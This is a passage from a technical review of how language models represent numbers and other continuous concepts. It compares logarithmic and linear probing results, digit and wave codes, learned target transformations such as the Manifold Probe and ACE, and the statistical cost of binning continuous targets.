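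They projected the activations onto the first principal component, averaged the positions within each group and compared the gaps between neighbouring groups. Their index β is the factor by which the gaps grow from one to the next. It converts easily to the exponent of a power law. If the number n sits at position n^γ, then the gap between 10^i and 10^(i+1) is

10^(γi) · (10^γ − 1)

so each gap is 10^γ times the one before. Hence β = 10^γ, and γ = log₁₀ β. A linear scale has γ = 1 and β = 10, and a square root has γ = 0.5 and β ≈ 3.2. A logarithm is the limiting case γ = 0, where all the gaps are equal and β is 1. With a negative γ, the line flattens out even faster than a logarithm.

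AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares, using the raw numbers as the target. This method finds the direction along which the activations have the largest covariance with the target. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the method trades off correlation with the target, which regression maximizes, against variance in the activations, which principal component analysis maximizes. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) recommends the method when the predictors are correlated or outnumber the examples, and both conditions are common in probing. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) had already used it to predict birth years from Llama 2 13B, reaching an R² of 0.91 with seven components.

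| Model | β, principal component | Exponent | β, partial least squares | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | −0.08 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | −0.27 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | −0.24 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.02 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only the principal components show systematic compression, but the contrast looks milder in the exponents. On the principal components, the exponents are all close to 0, the value for a logarithm. With partial least squares they are higher, but five of the six are still below 1, the value for a linear scale, so these lines are compressed too. The exception is Mistral-7B, whose β of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28, too large to distinguish it from a linear scale. The principal-component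 result for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean much either, because that component barely ordered the numbers.

AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the target, because the projection tends to take on the target's spacing. In an extreme case, a layer might only keep four groups of numbers apart, around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each group has its own entry, which is 1 for that group and 0 for the others, so the layer contains no order or distances. The first component in partial least squares weights each entry in proportion to its covariance with the target. With raw numbers as the target, the weights are therefore proportional to the four targets minus their mean, which are −2,767.5, −2,677.5, −1,777.5 and 7,222.5. The gaps between the projected groups are proportional to 90, 900 and 9,000, so β is 10 and the layer looks perfectly linear. With logarithms as the target, the gaps are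 equal, so β is 1 and the same layer looks perfectly logarithmic.

Principal components avoid this problem, but they don't by themselves separate a number's size from its length in digits. Each group of numbers has, on average, one more digit than the group before, so a layer that encoded only length would also give a β of about 1. To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia, letters gave almost the same results as numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between length and position (0.94 for numbers) and a β of 0.53 (0.54 for numbers). Letters also formed an ordered, compressed line in Mistral, but not in the other four models, where their rank correlations were between 0.11 and 0.57. In every model, the first component explained less of the variance for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%).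 Length alone could therefore explain the compressed line in Pythia and perhaps in Mistral, while in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 there is more reason to attribute the line to the numbers themselves.

The results were less consistent for facts that the models had to recall. With partial least squares, Llama-3.1-8B ordered people's birth years fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.84), but Llama-3.2-1B did not order them at all (0.03). Both models were mediocre on the populations of cities and countries, at 0.63 and 0.62.

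### Comparing distances between activations

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) uses representational similarity analysis, a four-step method from neuroscience that needs no probe and no projection onto a line.

1. Record an activation for each number. Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and averaged over five sentences for each.
2. Measure the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers, which gives 325 distances.
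3. Compute the 325 distances that a candidate scale predicts, such as |n₁ − n₂| for a linear scale and |log n₁ − log n₂| for a logarithmic one.
4. Rank both lists and compute the correlation between the ranks.

For example, a linear scale places 2 and 10 closer together than 10 and 20, because the differences are 8 and 10. A logarithmic scale places 2 and 10 further apart than 10 and 20, because the ratios are 5 and 2. The analysis compares how many of these orderings each scale gets right.

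This is a form of difference measurement, and the model's distances let us compare gaps, which a claim about spacing requires. But the rank correlation only measures how well those distances agree with a candidate scale. It does not test the axioms that would guarantee an interval scale, and those axioms can fail when activations follow a curve through a space with thousands of dimensions.

At the best-fitting layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. When Cacioli fitted the distances themselves instead of their ranks, the R² was 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithmic scale and 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes it almost a pure logarithm. The logarithmic scale also had the higher rank correlation at all 16 layers in the second half of both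 Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for numbers, durations and spatial distances. The same pattern was weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank correlations of up to 0.79 before the final layer.

These results strongly favour a compressed scale over a linear one, but they are weaker evidence about which compressed scale is right. This is partly because of the numbers Cacioli chose: 1 to 10, 15, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. These numbers are spaced almost logarithmically, and all except 15 and 150 have a single non-zero digit. Suppose a model represented them by their length and leading digit, with equal steps from 1 to 2, from 9 to 10, from 10 to 20 and so on, and with 15 and 150 half a step above 10 and 100. This scale would be linear within each power of ten, but the positions of the 26 numbers on it would still have a correlation of 0.99 with their logarithms.

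Cacioli acknowledges this kind of ambiguity. Any smooth compressive curve would produce similar rank correlations, and the comparison left out piecewise-linear scales like the one above. Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed roughly logarithmically, not that the model stores a logarithm. The number of digits alone is an unlikely explanation, since in a further analysis it explained 8% to 15% of the variance in the distances, while log magnitude explained 55% to 63%.

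### Jumps at 10 and 100

A follow-up by Cacioli (2026), *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested in six models whether the scale is smooth where numbers gain a digit. One candidate predicted distances from the logarithm alone. The other added 1 to the predicted distance whenever two numbers were on opposite sides of a digit boundary. The table gives the range of the best rank correlation across models.

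| Numbers tested | Logarithm alone | Logarithm plus jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20, boundary at 10 | 0.60–0.93 | 0.70–0.96 |
| 70 to 130, boundary at 100 | 0.14–0.44 | 0.32–0.68 |

The version with a jump fitted better in every model, at every layer in the main analysis. In the range around 100, the added amount is larger than any logarithmic distance, so this version places numbers on opposite sides of the boundary further apart than any two numbers on the same side. An artificial boundary at 15 did not improve the fit. The jump does not require a change in the number of tokens, because it also appeared at 10 in Llama-3, which encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens.

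A smooth logarithm can therefore describe the broad layout from 1 to 1,000 but fit the numbers around 100 poorly. The original test set could hardly show this, because it had only four numbers from 70 to 130 (70, 80, 90 and 100).

Evidence about spacing within a single power of ten is mixed. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences that involved counting, comparing, adding and other tasks. On a compressed scale, 8 and 9 should be more alike than 1 and 2. In BERT, an older language model, the activations followed this pattern in every task the researchers analysed for it. In Qwen2.5-Math, the pattern appeared when the task was to give a larger number or the next number, but not when it was to give a smaller or previous number. The amount of compression in that model seems to depend on the task, which a single exponent per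 layer cannot represent.

### Geometry and behaviour

Cacioli's first study also tested whether the models could compare magnitudes. The main task used expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" so that a model could not just compare digits. Llama chose the larger quantity 78.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20, similar to published values for people, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio between the quantities, while Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference.

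Models with a logarithmic layout still did poorly on some tasks. When asked to compare two numbers written in digits, Llama and Qwen were right 99.9% of the time, but Mistral was right 50.0% of the time because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. A version of Llama without instruction training had the same layout and also scored 50% on the main task. Llama and Mistral performed at chance on questions about durations and distances, but those questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting units.

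The effect of ratios on accuracy is weak evidence for a logarithmic scale, since a linear scale with noise proportional to magnitude would produce the same effect. Zhu et al. and Cacioli both intervened on the activations to test whether the models use the encoded magnitudes.

### What remains of the contradiction

Cacioli presents the first study as settling a dispute between AlQuabeh and colleagues, who found logarithmic spacing, and Zhu and colleagues, who found a linear encoding. Cacioli says Zhu's probes worked best with linear rather than logarithmic targets, but Zhu and colleagues used log₂ x as the target throughout and did not compare the two.

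As Cacioli argues, a logarithmic curve is close enough to a straight line over short ranges for linear probes to work. But this explains a result that Zhu and colleagues did not report, and the approximation does not hold over the range of their data. For numbers from 2 to 10 digits, a direction that encodes the logarithm predicts x with an R² of only 0.30.

AlQuabeh and colleagues read the title the same way, citing the paper for the common assumption that models space numbers evenly. But Yuchi and colleagues correctly describe the finding as a linear encoding in log space.

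Once the target is clear, the three studies largely agree, though each tested something different. Zhu and colleagues showed that a linear probe can decode the logarithm. AlQuabeh and colleagues showed that the direction with the most variation has roughly logarithmic spacing in several models, subject to the reservations about length. Cacioli showed that the order of distances fits a logarithmic scale much better than a linear one. These results don't rule out decoding x itself, since a single partial-least-squares component reached an R² between 0.67 and 0.81 with raw numbers as the target.

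### Numbers in scientific notation

A probe cannot as easily infer magnitude from a number's length when the same number can appear as 580 or as 5.8 × 10². Yuchi and colleagues trained ridge probes for log₂ magnitude on both notations together. In Mistral-7B, the probe at the best layer reached an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%, so a single probe can recover magnitude from both notations.

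A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. If both notations used the same direction and nothing else interfered, each probe should have transferred well. The probe trained on both notations may have combined directions that are partly specific to each, so its result does not show that the model had converted them to a common code.

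The fit was also much worse on numbers from scientific papers, with an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces. They attribute the 2.3% figure partly to probes that had adapted to a very specific prompt.

Even with the accurate probes, comparing predicted magnitudes was no better than guessing when two numbers differed by less than about 15%. Classifiers trained directly to pick the larger number did better, especially in four of the seven models. These classifiers may therefore use information other than the difference between the two decoded magnitudes.

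### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. They asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, in 5,000 problems with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. Llama 3 writes each of these totals as one token, so the pattern does not come from writing the answer digit by digit. If the model added magnitudes on a noisy number line, answers off by 1 or 2 should have been the most common mistakes.

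Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit. Its target was a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

where t is the digit. The ten digits are 36° apart, and 9 is next to 0. To read a number, they found the angle for each digit, rounded it to the nearest digit and joined the results. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, this recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Most other number bases gave accuracies below 20%. Placing all 2,000 values around one circle gave less than 1%.

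This is good evidence that the activations identify the digits. The failure of the single large circle is much weaker evidence against a magnitude code, because its values are only 0.18° apart. An error of 5° never changes a digit on the small circles but moves the answer by 28 on the large circle, so a coarse magnitude code could easily fail that test. Levy and Geva note that other codes for the same number may coexist with the digits.

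A linear probe for n would also partly succeed on a code made only of digit circles. For the numbers 0 to 999, a weighted sum of the two coordinates of each circle accounts for 63% of the variance in n, even though the circles determine n exactly. An R² of 0.63 can therefore come from either a noisy magnitude code or a perfect digit code.

### Waves of several lengths

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They used models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. One probe predicted the number directly, and another predicted its logarithm linearly and converted the result back. The third matched the embedding to a code of sines and cosines with many wavelengths, and the fourth matched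 it to the number in binary.

The probe with sines and cosines was the most accurate, and it was nearly perfect in most models. It could identify numbers that were missing from its training data, because the wave code for every integer was fixed in advance and the probe only had to learn how embeddings map onto it. All four probes failed on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, as they should. Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B had embeddings with little wave structure. Yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so accurate arithmetic does not require this pattern in the input embeddings.

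Kadlčík and colleagues say that their result contradicts Zhu's finding of a linear encoding, although they correctly describe Zhu's target as the logarithm. The two results are compatible. Kadlčík and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it rounded to the exact integer. A linear probe with normally distributed errors would need an R² of about 0.99999 to get half of the numbers from 0 to 999 right on that test. The wave probe's higher accuracy shows that it is more precise, but does not show that embeddings lack a rougher, logarithmic direction.

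In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the finding beyond the embeddings. They probed activations at every layer of six models while the models processed numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. A wave probe identified numbers absent from its training data with over 90% accuracy in most cases. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on bare arithmetic transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, but probes trained on sentences worked on both.

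A repeating pattern in a model's number embeddings is weaker evidence of what they represent than a probe that works. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of 0 to 999 in every model they examined. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a score where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer reached 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance after training on the same text, although its period-10 pattern was stronger. Its embeddings for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out along the directions of the pattern that the ten groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues also proved that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient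 for this kind of decoding.

### Several codes in one layer

A layer with thousands of dimensions can represent both a number's digits and its rough magnitude. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found one direction that followed the size of the numbers 1 to 9 and another, almost at right angles to it, that separated odd from even. A wave code can also contain a magnitude code, since a wave much longer than the range of numbers can rise steadily across it. Rough magnitude is enough to compare 20 with 900, but adding 132 and 238 requires the exact digits.

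The method determines which code a researcher finds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched for number neurons in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the best neuron's response had a correlation of at least 0.68 with its predicted response on held-out data. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number increases. The models also had neurons tuned to a particular number, like those in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A neuron that responds most to numbers in the middle of the range has a linear correlation near zero with the number, so this ranking puts it near the bottom however reliably it responds.

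## Estimating the transformation instead of assuming it

Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with a number fixes the shape of the relation in advance, and so does training a probe on n or on ln n. The alternative is to let the data choose the function, by fitting a transformation f of the target together with the probe's weights:

f(n) ≈ w·h + b

Estimating the transformation f together with the probe has a useless solution unless f is restricted. If f maps every number to 0, a probe with weights of 0 predicts the result perfectly. Every method for estimating f therefore restricts it in some way, and the restriction determines which transformations the method can find.

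### Monotone regression

If a target is ordinal, it is natural to let f change the spacing of the values but not their order. *Analysis of factorial experiments by estimating monotone transformations of the data* (Kruskal, 1965) looked for the monotone transformation that minimizes the squared errors of a linear model. For a probe of harm ratings from 1 to 4, the same idea gives a four-step loop.

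1. Fit the probe to the current targets, starting with 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Average the probe's outputs for the texts at each rating. Suppose each rating has equally many texts and the averages are 0.2, 1.4, 1.0 and 3.0.
3. Find the closest values that never decrease. Ratings 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both get their mean, 1.2, and the result is 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 3.0.
4. Rescale these values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, use them as the new targets, and repeat until they stop changing.

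Step 3 is monotone regression, and step 4 rules out the constant solution. The best-fitting targets are the same whether the raters' top category was originally coded as 4 or 9, as an ordinal scale requires.

The order constraint prevents f from rising and then falling, but lets it assign the same value to different ratings. Suppose an activation is 0 for texts rated 1 and 1 for texts rated 2, 3 or 4. With equally spaced targets, the probe has an R² of 0.60. Monotone regression gives ratings 2, 3 and 4 the same target, and R² rises to 1. This R² is correct for the fitted target, but that target only distinguishes rating 1 from the rest. A researcher who reports the R² therefore needs to report the fitted values too.

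### Box–Cox

Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*, restricted f to the family (y^λ − 1)/λ and estimated λ from the data. For a variable such as product quality, they saw no reason to prefer the original form to any monotone function of it, unless theory suggested a particular form. They treated physically additive quantities, such as the yield of a batch, differently, because the total over many batches depends on the mean yield, not the mean log yield.

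To estimate λ, they fit the linear model at a series of trial values. The likelihood is highest where s_λ × G^(1−λ) is smallest. Here s_λ is the standard deviation of the errors on the transformed scale, and G is the geometric mean of the data. When λ is 0, this product is s_log × G, the quantity from the earlier comparison of n with ln n. Values of λ whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

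A transformation with a single parameter has little freedom to create spurious structure, but the data may not determine the parameter's value. In *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted*, Box and Cox (1981) imagine two groups of measurements, one near 995 and the other near 1,005, each with a standard deviation of about 1. Over such a narrow range, 1/y is almost exactly a linear function of y, so only an enormous sample could show whether y or 1/y fits better. Yet the difference between the groups is about 10 on the y scale and about −0.00001 on the 1/y scale. Box and Cox argue that it makes no sense to report such a difference as a number without fixing the scale.

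Calendar years have the same problem. For years spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, a straight line accounts for 99.998% of the variance in the logarithm of the year, so no realistic probe could distinguish the year from its logarithm. This result depends on where the calendar starts, and the share falls to 83% if the count starts in 1949. Box and Cox also offered a version with a second parameter that shifts the origin.

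### Alternating conditional expectations

In *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, Breiman and Friedman (1982) presented alternating conditional expectations (ACE), an algorithm that transforms both the target and the predictors. The transformations don't have to follow a fixed formula or preserve the order of the values. With a target y and one predictor x, ACE searches for functions θ and φ that minimise the average of (θ(y) − φ(x))² while keeping the variance of θ(y) at 1.

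1. Start with θ(y) = y, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. For each x, set φ(x) to the average of θ(y) over the cases with that x.
3. For each y, set θ(y) to the average of φ(x) over the cases with that y, then rescale it to a variance of 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The result is the pair of transformations with the highest possible correlation. *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format* (2026) describes this pair as a fixed point because repeating steps 2 and 3 reproduces it. Continuous values rarely repeat in a sample, so in practice the algorithm averages over neighbouring values. This smoothing prevents the functions from passing through every data point.

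Breiman and Friedman tested ACE on simulated data for which the correct transformations were log y and sin x. Over 100 samples of 200 points, the transformations ACE found gave an average correlation of 0.808, compared with 0.814 for the true ones. ACE therefore hardly overfitted, but this problem had only one predictor, and a probe of Llama-2 has thousands.

Breiman and Friedman also applied ACE to Boston house prices. It left 11% of the variance unexplained, compared with 20% for transformations that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. But the two analyses transformed the price differently, so these are shares of different variances, like R² values for n and ln n. The program can also force the target's transformation to be monotone, using Kruskal's method. Breiman and Friedman advise running it without this constraint first, because a function that changes direction can reveal something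 about the data.

The estimated transformation sometimes reveals very little. In their 1985 comment *Some Observations on ACE Methodology*, Buja and Kass considered points spread evenly over a disk. The coordinates x and y are uncorrelated, but when x is near the edge, y has to be near 0. ACE therefore transforms both with parabolas, and the transformed values have a correlation of 1/3. Stretching the disk into an ellipse makes the best transformations switch abruptly from parabolas to straight lines once the correlation between x and y passes 1/4. A small change in the data can thus completely change the shape of the best transformations while barely changing the correlation they achieve.

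Buja and Kass's second example is closer to a probing dataset. The data form two separate clusters, one with low x and y and the other with high x and y. A step function of each variable then gives a perfect correlation, whatever the pattern inside the clusters. If a dataset contained only the dates of ancient rulers and modern singers, the best-predicted function of the date might only separate the two eras. Buja and Kass recommend examining the next-best functions as well as the best one.

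### How the Manifold Probe works

The Manifold Probe, which Alexander Modell introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, finds a whole sequence of functions. Unlike ACE, it transforms only the target, so the readout from the activations stays linear. The function f is a weighted sum of many fixed, smooth bumps called B-splines, and the analyst fits their weights, β. For examples with concept values zᵢ and activations hᵢ, the probe minimises

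Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

over f, w and b together, where f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data. The first term is the squared error, and the second is the ridge penalty. The third penalises bending. It is 0 for a straight line and large for a function that wiggles.

The first search gives the best-predicted function, f₁. The probe then repeats the search for an f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, an f₃ that is uncorrelated with both, and so on. Without the requirement that the functions be uncorrelated, every search would return f₁.

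All of these functions come from one calculation. For any given f, ridge regression provides the best w and b, and substituting them leaves an expression that depends only on β and is quadratic in it. Minimising it with the variance of f fixed at 1 is a generalised eigenvalue problem,

Mβ = νΣβ

where M combines the errors and penalties, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the B-splines. The solution with the smallest ν gives f₁, the next smallest gives f₂, and so on. Each ν equals the minimised value of the objective. Without penalties, the R² on N training examples is therefore 1 − ν/N.

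In practice, Modell prefers to alternate between two ridge regressions, one for w and one for β, much as ACE alternates between two averages. Alternating makes it easy to choose the penalties from the data along the way, and Modell proves that it converges to the same solution under mild conditions.

A final set of regressions predicts the activations from each function and so finds the direction u that goes with it. The estimated representation manifold is the curve or surface

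φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell proves that with unlimited data this recovers the true manifold, provided that everything else in the activations is added to the concept's contribution and varies independently of it. Independence is a strong assumption for real data. For example, songs from the 1950s and the 2010s differ in genre, so a curve for release dates could partly reflect genre.

In the artificial layer with a single direction carrying ln n, the R² of a linear probe for n varied widely between the three samples of numbers. If the penalties are negligible, the Manifold Probe finds f₁ = ln n with an R² of 1 in all three samples.

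After we add the noisy second direction, which carries n, the first function is still ln n. The second is the part of n that a linear function of ln n can't explain. Its R² is 0.06 for numbers from 100 to 200 and 0.995 for numbers from 1 to 1,000, so the number of functions a researcher can detect still depends on the range. If both directions were free of noise, every combination of n and ln n would have an R² of 1, and the order of the functions would be arbitrary.

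The bending penalty also depends on how the concept is coded. For numbers from 1 to 1,000 coded as n, the penalty is zero for the function n and 0.35 for ln n, after scaling both to a variance of 1. If the numbers are coded as ln n, the penalty is zero for ln n and 6.0 for n. A large λ_f would therefore bias the estimate toward whichever scale the researcher started with. Changing the calendar only multiplies the penalty by a constant, which can be offset by adjusting λ_f, so the method suits interval scales such as dates. Applying the penalty to harm ratings would mean assuming equal spacing between ratings, which an ordinal scale doesn't provide.

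### Dates and places in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark fixed their targets in advance. In Llama-2-7b, their linear probes reached an R² of 0.799 for the coordinates of US places and 0.788 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Small neural networks with 256 hidden units scored 0.819 and 0.746 on the same targets. Gurnee and Tegmark took the lack of improvement as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly. The comparison supports a linear readout of these targets, but it can't show whether the model encodes other functions of date or location more precisely.

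They suspected that their coordinates were not the model's own. When they left out whole countries or states, the probe put the missing places in roughly the right direction but not the right position. They inferred that the probe was partly memorising a conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones, and suggested that future work look for the model's coordinates directly.

Modell reused two of their datasets and the same model. After filtering, the datasets contained 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, each split evenly between training and testing. For dates, the best-predicted function was very close to the year itself at every layer, and its test R² closely followed that of an ordinary probe for the year. This is better evidence for the year than a high R² alone, since the method could have chosen any smooth function. It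 counts against a strongly curved scale, such as the logarithm of the number of years since 1949, but not against the logarithm of the calendar year, which would look the same because it is almost linear over this period.

For places, the best function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude. (Modell's sentence on this result repeats "time representations" from the sentence before, but the comparison with latitude and longitude belongs to the places half of the figure.) A flat map could also produce this result, because the method can choose any smooth function of the two coordinates together, including a tilted axis such as the distance from south-west to north-east, which might be easier to predict than either coordinate alone. Three functions were consistently much more predictable than the rest, which is better evidence that the model's map is curved, because a flat map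 needs only two.

To make the functions easier to interpret, Modell rotated them, replacing them with uncorrelated mixtures that are close to 0 for most values. The first five functions of time then separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values from 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the first 32 functions of location singled out individual states. This resembles Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models locate a place relative to the nearest points of a mesh, with finer meshes inside coarser ones. But this kind of rotation can also turn broad, smooth waves into separate peaks, so the peaks don't show that the model stores decades or states as units.

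Modell also shifted activations along the curve for dates, which changed the years the model gave. This is evidence about whether the model uses the curve.

### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one function even in the simplest case. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported one example, the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. With Monday at the top, each day's height is the cosine of its angle.

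| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, but the sine distinguishes them. No single continuous function can distinguish every point on a circle, because any such function takes the same value at two or more points.

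If a model represents the days of the week as a perfect circle, a probe trained to predict the numbers 1 to 7 would have an R² of 0.66, whichever day comes first. It would predict 3 for day 1 and 5 for day 7. A researcher might conclude that the model represents the days imprecisely, when the error comes from numbering a cycle as if it had two ends. A monotone transformation of the numbers can't fix this, since it keeps days 1 and 7 apart.

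If f can give each day any value, there are up to six uncorrelated functions to find, one fewer than the number of days. If the model places the days on a circle, a linear probe can decode only two of these functions, the cosine and the sine, or any rotation of the pair. If it instead gives each day its own separate direction, a probe can decode all six. Showing that the days lie on a circle therefore requires showing that a probe decodes the cosine and sine perfectly and that it fails on the other four.

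### Does a learned transformation make linearity trivial?

An obvious objection to estimating the transformation f is that almost anything looks linear if the target can be chosen afterwards. The objection is right that a suitable f almost always exists. If the average activation differs at all between values of a concept, some function of the concept is linearly decodable to some degree. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) even defines linear decodability as a change in the mean activation with the concept's value. Showing that such an f exists therefore tells us little more than that the activations carry some trace of the concept.

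Choosing f also gives the probe more chances to fit noise. Suppose the 4,096 activations in Llama-2-7b were random numbers unrelated to the release dates. With 14,751 training works and no penalties, a linear probe for a fixed target would still have a training R² of about 0.28. If the researcher could also choose f as the best combination of 280 smooth functions, the training R² would rise to about 0.41, according to a standard formula for random data. On held-out works, both probes would do no better than guessing the mean. Modell's test scores avoid this inflation because both f and w are fitted on the training half.

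Testing on held-out data is a weaker check when the test examples closely resemble the training examples. A probe trained on the release date of one Queen song can estimate another's from the band alone. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all works by the same creator on the same side of the split, whereas Modell says only that the data were split in half.

Random labels provide another check. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which linear probes scored well on random control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version in which each word type gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. For a learned transformation, the equivalent would be to give each creator a random date and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice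 of f.

Once these checks are in place, a learned transformation leads to falsifiable claims, such as claims about which functions are decodable. Modell's probe could have found that some other function of the date was more predictable than the year, as it did for latitude and longitude. A researcher can also name the candidate shapes in advance. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* compares a fixed list of shapes by how probable each makes the activations, and draws no conclusion if none wins or if the winner's correlation with the concept is below 0.5. This method can't discover a shape missing from the list.

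A new sample can also refute a claim about how well a function can be decoded, by showing that the reported R² was too high. Transfer is the hardest test, because the researcher has to keep both f and w fixed while the data change. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained classification probes on activations for bell-shaped distributions with means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes could separate the means at every layer, and the probe for 350 could be approximated by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. But each probe worked only near its own mean, and its performance fell with distance. A high score over the whole curve would not have shown that the best direction changes along it.

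A more flexible target doesn't guarantee transfer. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to predict the language level of learners' essays on the six-level European scale. One probe treated the levels as equally spaced numbers, another used only their order, and another treated them as separate categories. The probes failed to generalise from one collection of essays to another. Trying different spacings within a single collection would not have revealed this failure.

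## Cutting a continuous concept into bins

Binning merges most of a target's values, while estimating a transformation changes their spacing. Researchers bin because categories are easy to explain and score, and because many datasets are already binned. Psychologists identified the drawbacks of binning long before researchers began probing language models.

### What a median split loses

A median split labels values above the median "high" and those below it "low". Suppose a concept X has a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the binary target D is +1 for high values and −1 for low ones. *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996) derives the loss as follows.

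1. D also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between X and D is the average of X·D.
2. X·D is the size of X without its sign, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80.
3. Suppose a readout has a correlation of r with X and otherwise contains only independent noise. The noise is unrelated to D too, so the readout's correlation with D is 0.80r.

Squaring the unrounded factor gives 0.64, so the readout explains 64% as much variance in the binary target as in the graded one. Even a perfect readout of X has an R² of only 0.64 for D.

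The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that a cut half a standard deviation from the mean keeps 58% of the explained variance, a cut at one standard deviation keeps 44%, and a cut at one and a half keeps 27%. With 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a median split lowers the chance of detecting the correlation from 78% to 57%, equivalent to discarding 30 cases. Using more bins reduces the loss. Three bins with equal numbers of cases keep 79% of the explained variance, and four keep 86%.

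Researchers usually score a binary probe by accuracy, which has its own relation to r. If the readout and the concept are both normal and we split both at the median, they fall on the same side with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A readout with an R² of 0.50 on the graded concept is therefore 75% accurate on the binary one, and a readout with an R² of 0.81 is 86% accurate. Vargha and colleagues used the same result to correct Cohen, who had assumed that splitting both variables multiplies their correlation by 0.80 twice. This is wrong because two identical variables remain identical after both are split, so their correlation stays at 1.

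In a small sample, binning can raise a correlation by chance. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, simulated samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, and a median split increased the correlation in 41% of them. A higher correlation after binning is therefore not evidence that the concept has two natural categories.

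### Splitting two related predictors

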